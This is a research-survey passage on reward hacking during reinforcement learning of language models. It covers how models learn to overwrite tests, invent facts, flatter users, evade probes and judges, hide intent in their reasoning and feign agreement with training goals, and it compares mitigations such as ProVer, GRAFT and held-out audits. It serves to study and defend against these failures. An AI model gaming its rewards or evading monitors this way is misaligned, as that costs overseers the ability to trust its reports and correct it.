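A judge's systematic errors depend on features of the run that the agent can produce more of. Averaging several answers from the same judge reduces only the random errors. Even in mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong, *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning easily exploits judges given a prompt but no examples.

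### Three tasks with a loophole

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compares random errors with the errors of real judges. Wong, Engels and Nanda built three training environments in which cheating earns reward.

| Task | What earns a reward | How the model can cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Solve a programming problem | 3 for passing the tests, plus 0.5 for code that compiles | Overwrite the function that runs the tests |
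| Answer a patient's question | 1 for agreeing with a physician's answer, 0.5 for agreeing with the patient's own wrong guess | Agree with the patient |
| Write a one-paragraph biography | The number of facts (counted double), the share that are true, and the quality of the writing | Invent facts |

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 400 updates on each of the first two tasks and 200 on the third. Each update used 16 problems, with 16 answers to each. They repeated every experiment with ten random seeds. On the standard set of programming problems, the model learned to overwrite the tests in all ten runs, although nobody prompted it to cheat or showed it how. In the biographies, its score for detail rose from 0.30 to 0.96, while the share of true facts fell from 0.23 to 0.11. When each fact counted only once, training raised the share of true facts to 0.49.

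In all three tasks, the model wrote a single answer without visible reasoning. It issued no commands, and the labels applied to whole answers. The results therefore bear on long agent runs only by analogy.

Wong and colleagues then added monitors, which flag suspected cheating. One was a judge, Qwen3 235B, which was given a description of the task and of reward hacking in general that didn't mention the loophole. The other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity as it processes an answer. For the programming task, they trained the probe on examples of deception from unrelated datasets. In the basic version, they subtracted a penalty from the reward for each flagged answer.

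On the programming task, most runs still ended in cheating. With the loophole closed, the models trained with the judge solved 12.7% of the test problems, only slightly more than the untrained model, and those trained with the probe solved slightly fewer. The cheating answers had changed in ways that made the judge less accurate without improving the code. The models trained with the probe first found cheating answers that it already misclassified. Once cheating was common, their internal activity also shifted in a direction that lowered the probe's score. The penalty alone was enough to cause this shift, although training never optimised the models directly against the probe.

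### Random errors against real ones

Wong and colleagues made monitors that the model couldn't exploit by randomly flipping some of the correct labels, which gave accuracies of 90%, 70% and 50%. The 90% and 70% monitors suppressed cheating and let the model learn the task at least as well as the real monitors of equal or higher accuracy.

They explain the 90% monitor's success by comparing average rewards. Their figures fit a penalty of 3, the same size as the reward for passing. A cheating answer earns 3.5, and the monitor catches nine out of ten:

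$$3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8$$

At the point where cheating usually took off, the model solved about 35% of the problems honestly. An honest attempt earns 0.5 for code that compiles and 3 if it passes, and the monitor wrongly flags one in ten:

$$0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25$$

An honest attempt therefore earns more reward than cheating. By the same arithmetic, the two break even when the monitor is 82.5% accurate. At 70% accuracy, cheating earns 1.40 and an honest attempt only 0.65, so the 70% monitor compares well in large part because the real monitors did so badly.

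The simulated monitors also differ from the probe in more than their random errors. On test answers from the programming task, the probe was right 76% of the time, but it caught only 51% of the cheating and flagged 9.6% of the other answers. At those rates, with a penalty of 3, cheating would earn a reward of about 1.97 and trying about 1.26. Cheating would therefore have earned more from the start, even if the model had never learned to evade the probe. The accuracy figure doesn't show this because it counts missed cheats and false alarms equally.

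Wong and colleagues' comparison of four language models as judges is better evidence that exploitable errors matter. All four did about equally well on a fixed set of answers before training, but the more capable judges tended to lose less accuracy during training. Models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. Reasoning before scoring helped Qwen3 235B but harmed GLM 5.1.

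The incentive to cheat also depends on the model's ability. With a 90% monitor, trying to solve the problems earns more reward than cheating only if the model solves more than 20% of them. When Wong and colleagues used easier problems, which raised the starting success rate from 20% to 49%, the share of unmonitored runs that ended in cheating fell from 100% to 60%, and cheating began about 70 updates later. Doubling the length of training on the easier problems made little difference.

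### Stronger penalties and more evasion

A larger penalty makes detected cheating less attractive, but it also makes escaping detection more valuable. The table shows the same calculation for a monitor with 90% accuracy at three penalty sizes.

| Penalty | Cheating | Honest attempt | Gain from escaping detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.15 | 1.40 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 2.70 |
| 6 | −1.90 | 0.95 | 5.40 |

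With the small penalty, the model can gain reward by cheating even when the monitor catches it. With the large penalty, it gains reward by cheating only if it finds answers that the monitor misses, and training then rewards it heavily for finding them.

Experiments by Wong and colleagues broadly follow this pattern. The researchers varied the size of the penalty, how readily the monitor raised a flag, and whether the penalty was fixed or rose with the monitor's score. They measured a monitor's strength as the average penalty relative to the rest of the reward during the first 20 updates. Fewer runs ended in cheating when monitors were stronger (a correlation of −0.65). Under weak monitors, the model learned to cheat despite the penalties, without any evasion. Stronger probes were also associated with larger shifts in the model's internal activity, but this correlation was much weaker (0.24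 in absolute value). At the strongest setting, 40% of the runs degenerated into answers that were all wrong but lowered the probe's score. The judges' scores varied too little for a similar analysis, so the evidence that stronger monitors lead to more evasion comes mostly from probes.

The monitor can also be used more weakly, to drop flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. This prevented the shift in internal activity, but the model still found cheating answers that the probe misclassified. Dropping flagged answers brought no benefit with judges.

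Better settings carried over to the other two tasks. Wong and colleagues made the monitors flag more readily and replaced some hard problems with easier ones. They also used a stronger judge and, when using probes, dropped flagged answers. In the medical task, these settings reduced cheating by 22.4 percentage points with the probe and 23.2 with the judge, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biography task, the judge reduced cheating by 86.2 points and the probe by only 9. Even with the judge, the share of true facts reached only 0.32, compared with 0.49 when training without the loophole.

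At the threshold that worked in the medical task, the probe also flagged 48% of the acceptable answers in a test set. That rate would be hard to tolerate in a long run, because a step judge would raise about 24 false alarms over 50 clean steps.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) reports the same kind of evasion in models of other sizes, from 135 million to 8 billion parameters, where penalties for detected cheating led to cheating that the monitor missed. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) concludes from an analysis of incentives that if breaking a safety rule still earns more on average than keeping it, even after penalties, further training can make the agent better at evading the monitor and so less safe. On Wong and colleagues' figures, this condition is easy to meet, because an undetected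 cheat earns 3.5, far more than an honest attempt under any of the three penalties.

### Why step labels give more openings

Process rewards had a reputation for this problem before agents became common. In January 2025, DeepSeek-AI gave three reasons for leaving process reward models out of DeepSeek-R1. It found that steps in general reasoning were hard to define, and that they were hard to label because models labelled them poorly and people couldn't label enough of them. It also argued that using a model as the judge inevitably leads to reward hacking, after which developers have to retrain the judge. The first two reasons matter much less for agents, because an agent's command is a natural step and decision models such as JEV can score every step with little compute. Reward hacking is still a problem, and labelling steps makes it worse in some ways.

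Training can reinforce a judge's mistake only after the agent samples a step that the judge overrates, and long runs contain many steps. Suppose the judge overrates one step in a thousand. In a group of 16 single-step answers, the chance that at least one is overrated is about 1.6%. In a group of 16 runs, the chance of at least one overrated step is 55% if each run has 50 steps and 96% if each has 200.

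An agent can also collect the same wrong reward many times in one run. If the judge overrates a behaviour by 0.1 and the agent repeats it at each of *T* steps, the excess reward is 0.1*T*. Random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3 per step add up to only $0.3\sqrt{T}$, because they partly cancel. The random error is three times the bias after one step, equal to it after nine, and less than a third of it after 100. Averaging the step scores, as SeekJudge does, keeps the total from growing with the length of the run but doesn't change the ratio of random error to bias.

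Step-level credit probably speeds up the learning of exploits as well, because it reinforces exactly the step that the judge got wrong.

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) makes a related point about reward shaping, that every component developers add to the reward gives the policy something else to exploit. Behavioural labels are particularly vulnerable because many reward signs of careful work, which an agent can produce without working carefully. In Fan and colleagues' test of a simple rule, the agent avoided every listed fault by looking around.

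In the date-parser run, the agent could avoid the flag for an unverified claim without fixing the bug. After the faulty edit at step 9, it could rerun the project's 40 tests, none of which involves a date with slashes. All 40 would pass, so the message "All tests pass" would be true. The judge would be correct not to flag it, even though the bug remained. To catch the problem, the judge would need to determine whether the tests could have exposed the bug, which is much harder than determining whether the agent ran them.

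DeepSeek-AI's "inevitably" is too strong for training runs of ordinary length. After 150 rounds of training on JEV's step scores, Fan and colleagues' agent still did better on the games' own check than one trained with plain GRPO. A judge that makes errors is still useful if training stops before the agent finds them, or if exploiting them brings less reward than doing the task.

### When a label stops measuring behaviour

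A developer who doesn't use a label as a reward can use it to measure what the agent does. Once it becomes part of the reward, a fall in the number of flags has two possible explanations. Let *b* be the share of runs with the bad behaviour, *d* the share of those that the judge catches, and *a* its false-alarm rate. The share of runs that get a flag is

$$f = b\,d + (1-b)\,a$$

Suppose that 20% of the agent's reports are false, and that the judge catches 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It then flags about 19% of runs before training and 3% after. The drop could mean that only about 2% of reports are now false and the judge still catches 90% of them, or that 20% are still false and the judge now catches only 11%.

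Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that a monitor which works early in training may miss bad behaviour later, once its verdicts are part of the reward. Hidden tests don't cover behaviour such as honest reporting, so the developer needs another measure for it.

Checking the results with a second judge helps only to the extent that the two judges make different mistakes, and they may make the same ones. In three of the programming runs that Wong and colleagues examined, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, which had played no part in the reward, fell by 34%, 33% and 30% on the same answers. The margins of error are wide, and Wong and colleagues suggest that stronger judges or better prompts might have remained accurate. Still, the result weakens the evidence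 from checks such as the one in *MiRL*, which used a second language model to confirm that false claims about tests had become rarer.

A measure can also become less reliable while the behaviour stays under control. Wong and colleagues trained another probe on cheating answers from the programming task itself. It suppressed cheating in new training runs, but the model's internal activity shifted about as much as it had with the ordinary probe (an average change in the probe's score of −0.32, compared with −0.24). A developer who later used that probe to detect cheating would get less reliable results, even though the training run looked like a success.

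### Reasoning that leaves out the cheating

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of cheating. In 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that penalising a model when a monitor flags its reasoning can lead it to hide its intentions and keep cheating. A natural precaution is to keep the reasoning out of the reward and use it only for monitoring.

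That precaution may not be enough. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open-weight models on rewards that conflicted with their instructions, with no monitor involved. One task set a word limit, but only answers that exceeded it earned the reward. In another, the models had to score pairs of answers that people had liked equally, and the reward favoured answers from Google's Gemini over those from Claude. In the third, a programming task, a solution earned the reward only if it passed some of the tests and failed at least one. They also trained the same models on correct rewards for comparison.

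By the end, models trained on the faulty rewards cheated in 87% of cases on average, while the comparison models gave the same kind of answer in 5%. A separate language model read each task and the reasoning, but not the answer, and checked whether the model was pursuing an aim other than the task. It flagged only 18% of the cheating answers. In the word-limit task, some answers were three times the limit even though the reasoning before them was mainly about staying within it.

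Yan and Hewitt also scored the monitor by multiplying the share of the wrongly trained models' outputs that it flagged by the share of the comparison models' outputs that it correctly left unflagged. A perfect monitor would score 1, and tossing a coin would score 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5). The monitor averaged 0.17. So, at least with this prompt, it could not use the reasoning to tell which reward had shaped the model.

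These rewards always directly contradicted the instructions, a more extreme case than a judge that occasionally overrates a step. The programming results also varied widely between training runs, and a judge of agent steps has more evidence because it reads the commands as well as the reasoning. But the experiment undermines the assumption that reasoning stays informative as long as nobody trains against it. An agent that learns to exploit a judge's mistake may still write sensible plans for the task.

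### Spread to other behaviour

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) found in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* that a model that learns to cheat on its training tasks can also start to misbehave in other ways. They gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it on real programming environments from Anthropic. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more likely to feign agreement with its training goals, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage research code. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations restored good behaviour in chats, but some of the bad behaviour persisted when the model worked as an agent. This fits Baum's argument that an agent that can tell safety training from task training can learn to follow the rules only during safety training.

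The information about cheating makes this result harder to apply elsewhere, because the model knew what it was exploiting. An agent that slowly drifts towards commands a judge overrates may have no such knowledge. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward hacking, an unintended action that earns a high reward, from reward-seeking, which is reasoning about what will earn a high reward and acting on it. The boat that circled the lagoon in CoastRunners hacked its reward without any concept of reward. A model can also seek reward without hacking it, for example by declining to cheat because it expects a grader to notice. It then behaves as intended, but perhaps only while it believes that a grader is watching.

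Researchers disagree about whether ordinary training produces reward-seeking. In July 2026, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for misalignment, and OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning can increase it. They took copies of a model from different points in training and used artificial documents to teach each one what its grader and some other authority, such as the user, liked. They then measured whose preferences the model followed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project on one family of models, so it shows that the effect isn't universal but doesn't show that the first result was wrong. Both studies looked at training that rewards checkable results, so they leave open whether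 labels on steps make reward-seeking more or less likely.

Good behaviour can spread too. OpenAI trained models by reinforcement learning on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk. These models did better on more than 80% of over 50 separate benchmarks than models trained with the same computing power but without those situations. If labels for honest reporting work as intended, they might improve honesty beyond the tasks on which the agent trained. But if the agent learns only to satisfy the judge, quite different behaviour could spread to other tasks.

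A trait can also become more common without being rewarded itself, if it tends to occur in runs that are rewarded. Suppose 40% of an agent's runs have a certain trait, and those runs pass 60% of the time while the others pass 50%. With the same update rule as in the closing-report example, the trait would appear in 64% of runs after 100 updates, whether or not it helped the agent pass.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring such pressures. It quantifies which parts of training make a trait more or less common. The researchers intend the measurements as a shared basis for comparing and testing the mostly qualitative arguments about why models change during reinforcement learning. A developer who adds a step label could use such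 measurements to find which other habits the label promotes.

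## Limiting how far training relies on the judge

A judge's mistakes do the most damage when its labels are used directly in the reward. Capped rewards, programmed checks and calibration against success reduce that damage. Developers can go further by narrowing the judge's task, calculating step credit without it, or using its flags for something other than the reward. They can also keep some checks out of training to find out whether the agent has learned to satisfy the judge.

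### A judge that only proposes

In ProVer, the method of Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, the judge picks which steps to examine, and fresh attempts at the task determine their credit. The trainer samples eight runs of a task. If some of them pass, but fewer than half, the judge reads one passing run, searches the failed ones for recurring difficulties, and picks up to four consecutive steps that may have made the difference. The trainer then restores the environment to its state just before those steps and lets the current agent continue to the end eight times. It does the same from the point just after them. The estimated credit is

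$$\hat\Delta = \frac{\text{passes from after}}{8} - \frac{\text{passes from before}}{8}$$

If the estimate is positive, the trainer adds it to the GRPO advantage of the chosen steps. Otherwise nothing changes.

Suppose two of eight date-parser runs pass. ProVer doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so each passing run has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. In one of them, the agent adds the faulty pattern for two-digit years, calls the function on 31/12/2026 again, sees the wrong year and corrects the pattern. The judge picks the call and the correction. Two of eight continuations that start before the call pass, as do seven of eight that start after the correction. The estimate is therefore 0.875 − 0.25 = 0.625, which raises the advantage of these two steps to 0.75 + 0.625 = 1.375, while the rest of the run stays at 0.75.

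If the judge had picked the step that lists the project's files, the pass rate would have been about the same from both points. A bad proposal from the judge wastes 16 continuations, but the agent gets no reward for the judge's approval. If the agent learned to produce steps that the judge favours, those steps would only be tested more often.

The test is noisy. If it runs eight continuations from each point and the true pass rate is 25% at both points, a useless group of steps still gets a positive estimate about 39% of the time. Because the trainer ignores negative estimates, luck alone gives such steps an average bonus of about 0.09. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* describes a similar problem in methods that compare actions taken from the same state. With few rollouts, rare lucky actions can get far too much credit, and training becomes unstable later.

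Jung and colleagues trained two small Qwen3.5 models for 100 updates on ALFWorld, WebShop and SearchQA, in which the agent answers questions by searching a collection of documents. The table gives success rates for the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | SearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 93.8% | 45.7% | 40.9% |
| GRPO with as many extra rollouts as ProVer | 93.3% | 44.9% | 41.2% |
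| Judge labels every action directly | 95.3% | 48.1% | 43.5% |
| ProVer with randomly chosen steps | 94.0% | 42.4% | 42.8% |
| ProVer | 98.3% | 47.9% | 47.0% |

Averaged over the three tasks, ProVer raised success from 60.1% to 64.4% for this model and from 54.1% to 59.4% for a 2-billion-parameter model. GRPO did no better with the extra rollouts, so they don't explain the gain. The choice of steps also matters, since on SearchQA 62.5% of the steps the judge proposed got a positive estimate, compared with 19.5% of randomly chosen steps.

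The method in the third row is the most relevant comparison because it uses the same language model, GPT-5.4 mini, to label actions instead of proposing them. ProVer did better in five of the six combinations of model and task. But the two methods also differ in other ways, and the reported margins of error come from repeating the evaluation, not the training, so small differences in results may not mean much.

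The agent generated 2% to 17% more text than with GRPO, and the judge cost $4 to $11 per training run. A larger judge, GPT-5.4, did no better than the mini version on any of the three tasks.

ProVer needs an environment that the trainer can restore exactly. Tian and colleagues had to drop some starting points for MiRL because the environments responded differently when replayed, and an agent that uses live websites would have this problem more often. ProVer also does not use groups in which every run fails, where denser feedback would help most. It adds credit only to passing runs, so useful steps in failed runs get no extra credit.

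### Step credit without a judge

When the trainer knows the correct answer, it can measure progress without asking a judge. *TRACE* does this for research agents. A frozen copy of the original model reads the record after each tool call, and the trainer calculates how probable that model finds the correct answer. Let $d_k$ be the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens after *k* calls, plus 0.1. The basic credit for the next call is

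$$\delta_k = \log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

The ratio makes the credit depend on how much of the remaining gap a call closes. If the average negative log-probability falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the credit is log(0.3/0.2), or about 0.41. A fall from 5.1 to 5.0 gives a credit of only about 0.02, although the raw change is the same. The trainer then shares each call's credit with the two calls before it and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage with a weight of 0.2.

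On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of hard research questions with a fixed set of documents, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 7.2% to 30.0% with GRPO and to 35.6% with *TRACE*. A 30-billion-parameter model improved from 8.4% to 36.4% with GRPO and to 42.6% with *TRACE*. *TRACE* also beat GRPO at both sizes on three benchmarks that use the open web. Each result comes from a single training run, but *TRACE* scored higher in every comparison.

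In tests on the smaller model, giving the step credit too much weight lowered the score to 31.1%, and sharing the credit over too many calls lowered it to 28.9%, which is below GRPO's score.

The frozen model can't drift during training, but an agent might still exploit it. The record includes the agent's search queries, so an agent that put a list of possible answers into a query might raise the probability of the correct one without finding any evidence. The method also needs a short answer whose probability it can measure. Many different patches would repair the date parser, and an agent that was close to one of them might not make the developers' own patch any more probable. The method's creators acknowledge that they don't know whether the probability of a reference answer reliably measures progress on code and open-ended work.

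Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, need only to know which of two whole runs was better. Their method, iStar, trains a second language model on pairs of the agent's runs, so that it makes the better run more probable and the worse one less probable. The reward for action $a_t$ after the record $h_t$ is

$$r_t = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

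where $\pi_\phi$ is the second model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the agent before the update, and β sets the scale. If the second model gives an action a probability of 0.3 and the agent gives it 0.2, the reward is positive. Nobody labels any steps. The second model has to work out which actions distinguish good runs from bad ones, and it trains on new pairs at every update, so it keeps up with changes in the agent's behaviour.

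In WebShop, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by a method similar to GRPO reached 77.4% success without iStar's step rewards and 86.5% with them. In a visual version of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the step rewards raised success from 86.3% to 91.7%. Each figure is an average of the best validation scores from three training runs, which inflates all of them somewhat.

Liu and colleagues also tested iStar in SOTOPIA, a set of simulated social situations where GPT-4o scores how well the agent achieved its goal. They report gains of 14% and 48% on the hard situations, but the scores rose from 7.92 to 8.06 and from 6.68 to 7.16 on a ten-point scale, or about 2% and 7%. These conversations have no checkable result, so the step rewards still depend on a model's opinion of the whole run and would inherit any bias in it. The second model can also reward habits that merely accompany success,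 as a careless calibration can.

Several other methods assign credit to steps using information that training already produces. *AttnSR* (2026) uses attention, the weights that determine how much a language model draws on each earlier part of the text. It works backwards from the last step to find the steps that later ones drew on, and gives them most of the credit or blame for the outcome. Success in ALFWorld rose from 91.2% to 97.1%, compared with 92.3% when later steps got more credit regardless of attention. Of the gains on three benchmarks, only the ALFWorld gain from 91.2% to 97.1% remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

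*VICT* (2026) takes each condition in the final check and traces it back to the actions that satisfied it. For example, a program that checks a flight booking might test the route and the price separately. The method works only if the check consists of separate conditions like these.

### The return of the learned critic

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older method that GRPO simplified, also gives credit to individual steps. It trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward from any point in an attempt, and a step gets credit if the prediction rises after it. The Chinese developer Z.ai returned to PPO for its model GLM-5.2, which the company's announcement, *GLM-5.2* (2026), presents as built for long tasks. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, the attempts were so long that the team split them into pieces, which were hard to average as GRPO requires.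 A critic can assess each attempt without comparing it with others.

Critics are least reliable early in a long run, when developers most need them. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) tested how often a standard critic ranked the better of two actions higher in ALFWorld and WebShop. At steps far from the end of the run, the critic did little better than chance.

A more accurate critic doesn't necessarily produce a better agent. *T1* (2026) made the critic of a 27-billion-parameter terminal agent learn faster. The critic's predictions became useful after 30 updates instead of 50, but the agent's reward didn't rise. The paper concluded that the problem lay in what the tasks and their checks rewarded.

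### Behaviour that the outcome ignores

All of these methods can credit a step only for affecting the outcome or being associated with it. An honest closing message and a false one lead to the same hidden-test result, so fresh continuations, a critic or comparisons of whole runs would not reward the honest one more. To teach honest reporting, the developer needs some signal about honesty, which usually comes from a judge.

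These methods also reinforce cheating when the outcome check allows it. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* reports that GLM-5.2 learned during training to download code from GitHub instead of writing it, and did so more often than its predecessor. Suppose 25% of continuations pass before the agent downloads a finished solution, and all of them pass afterwards. ProVer would give the download a bonus of 0.75, which accurately measures how much the step helped the agent pass but rewards it for cheating.

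### Sending the lesson to a part that developers remove

A developer who wants to discourage such cheating still needs a monitor to flag it. But Wong and colleagues found that penalizing flagged runs also rewards the agent for cheating in ways the monitor misses. GRAFT, a method from Cloud and coauthors, instead uses the flag to decide which part of the model learns from a run, and leaves the reward unchanged.

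Before training, the researchers add two sets of new neurons, the retain adapter and the forget adapter, to a frozen model. When training ends, they remove the forget adapter and keep the retain adapter.

| Run | Retain adapter | Forget adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | Normal update | Normal update |
| Flagged | No update | Double update |
| Separate task without the loophole | Normal update | Switched off |

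Doubling the update keeps the total pressure towards the flagged behaviour about the same. Without the doubling, the flag would act as a mild penalty. The runs in the last row train the model in the form developers will use. In the talk *Gradient Routing*, one of the researchers said of unwanted behaviour, "We let it happen, but we try to control where it happens."

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B and a number puzzle. Given 44, 19 and 35, for example, the model has to reach 98 using each number once. It returns an answer and the code that tests it, and earns the reward if the answer passes. It can therefore cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by deleting the rule about using each number once, or by swapping in an easier puzzle. The monitor detected only the tests that always pass.

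| Training | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Penalty for flagged runs | about 26% |
| Two adapters, flags ignored | about 22% |
| GRAFT, after removing the forget adapter | 1.6% |

The penalty eliminated the first kind of cheating, but the model switched to deleting the rule. With GRAFT, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of runs before the researchers removed the forget adapter, and it cheated in almost none afterwards. In a version where cheating is impossible, the model also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training.

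The kinds of cheating that the monitor couldn't detect never became common with GRAFT, probably because GRAFT rewards detected and undetected cheats equally. An agent that has found one reliable cheat therefore gains nothing by switching to another.

A much smaller model, with 135 million parameters, showed the same pattern in six toy tasks. In one, answers to questions such as "What color is a banana?" earned a little extra reward for each emphatic word. The monitor flagged "actually", "exactly" and "quite" but not "indeed". When training penalised the flagged words, the model learned to say "indeed" all the time. GRAFT avoided this kind of evasion in all six tasks.

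### How far GRAFT's results reach

The reinforcement learning experiments all used single answers, models of at most 8 billion parameters, and monitors that were simple programs with a known blind spot. None used a language model as the judge. The researchers also picked tasks in which penalties were known to fail, so the results don't show how often penalties fail in practice. When they changed the puzzle so that cheating was possible on only half of the prompts, GRAFT did no better than a simpler method that adds an instruction to the prompt during training and removes it afterwards.

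The one test with long agent runs used imitation learning instead of reinforcement learning. Qwen3-32B learned from recorded coding runs, half of which contained cheating, with only a fifth of the cheating runs labelled. When explicitly told to cheat on 99 new tasks, the model trained with GRAFT never did, while a model trained only on honest runs cheated on about 30%. Without that instruction, cheating rates were below about 5% for most methods, so GRAFT had little room to do better. Each method was trained once.

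GRAFT can fail if the agent cheats in every run, because no honest runs remain for the retain adapter to learn from. This happened in one version of a toy sorting task, where a penalty worked slightly better. Useful skills can also end up in the forget adapter and be lost when it is removed. Without the separate training of the retain adapter, performance fell to near zero in two of the six toy tasks.

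In long runs, even a low false-alarm rate per step could flag at least one step in most clean runs. Routing every flagged run to the forget adapter would then throw away most of what the agent learned. Routing only the flagged steps might avoid this, but the experiments didn't test it.

GRAFT also limits the unwanted behaviour that training adds, but it does not correct behaviour the model already had. On a second programming task, the untrained model cheated 11.5% of the time and the finished GRAFT model 9.9%. If a model already makes false claims about its tests, GRAFT may stop training from making them more common, but it does not reward honesty.

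GRAFT still needs flags. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes a method that replaces labelled runs with a direction in the model's internal activity, which is used to decide where updates go. The method suppressed cheating in an easy environment, but it also did so with a direction based on the difference between vampires and werewolves, so the result doesn't show that the method had identified cheating.

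### Checks that stay out of the reward

Developers need a way to find out when the training judge stops working, whatever its role. In the puzzle experiment, anyone relying on the monitor alone would have concluded that the model had stopped cheating. The researchers discovered the 26% only because they also ran a test that wasn't used in training. Developers can similarly reward some labels and only measure others. If the agent stops making unverified claims but starts running tests that can't expose the bug, a label kept out of the reward can reveal the change. The developer has to think of that label in advance, though, whereas the researchers knew what to test for because they had built the loopholes themselves.

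A second judge is easier to add. The developer gives a sample of runs to a model from another company, with a differently worded prompt, and checks whether its flag rate changes along with the training judge's. Suppose both judges flag 19% of reports at the start. If the training judge later flags 3% and the second judge still flags 15%, the agent has probably learned to satisfy the training judge. Agreement between judges, as in the check of MiRL, is weaker evidence than disagreement, because different judges can make the same mistakes, as they did in Wong and colleagues' experiment.

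People can tell whether the agent has become honest or has learned to evade the judge by checking a small random sample of runs that the judge did not flag. In the earlier example, flags fell from 19% of runs to 3%. About 0.2% of unflagged reports would be false if the agent had become honest, compared with about 18% if it had learned to evade the judge. A reviewer who read 20 unflagged reports would find at least one false report less than 5% of the time in the first case and 98% of the time in the second. At the 30 to 40 minutes per trace that Deshpande and colleagues' annotators needed, the review would take 10 to 13 hours, or less if the reviewer checked only the closing messages. It would still miss false reports that fool careful readers as well as the judge.

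Automatic audits are possible when the score is a prediction of success. *FOCUS* (2026) used a fixed set of situations to compare its critic's predictions with the results of many continuations that the critic had not influenced. Agreement improved steadily over training, and a fall would have been a clear warning. This kind of audit can't check honesty labels because there is no result to compare them with.

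When the checks diverge, a developer can go back to an earlier version of the agent, or correct the judge with examples of what it missed and resume training. In either case, the outside check becomes less independent. A developer who repeatedly picks the version that a second judge scores highest also selects for that judge's mistakes, though much more weakly than training does. Saving one check for the end is therefore safer.

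The experiments support parts of this procedure. They show that a measure outside the reward can expose cheating that the training monitor misses, and that a second language model can share the first one's errors. Stopping when judges diverge, the size of the gap that should trigger a stop, and regular human audits during training are still only advice.
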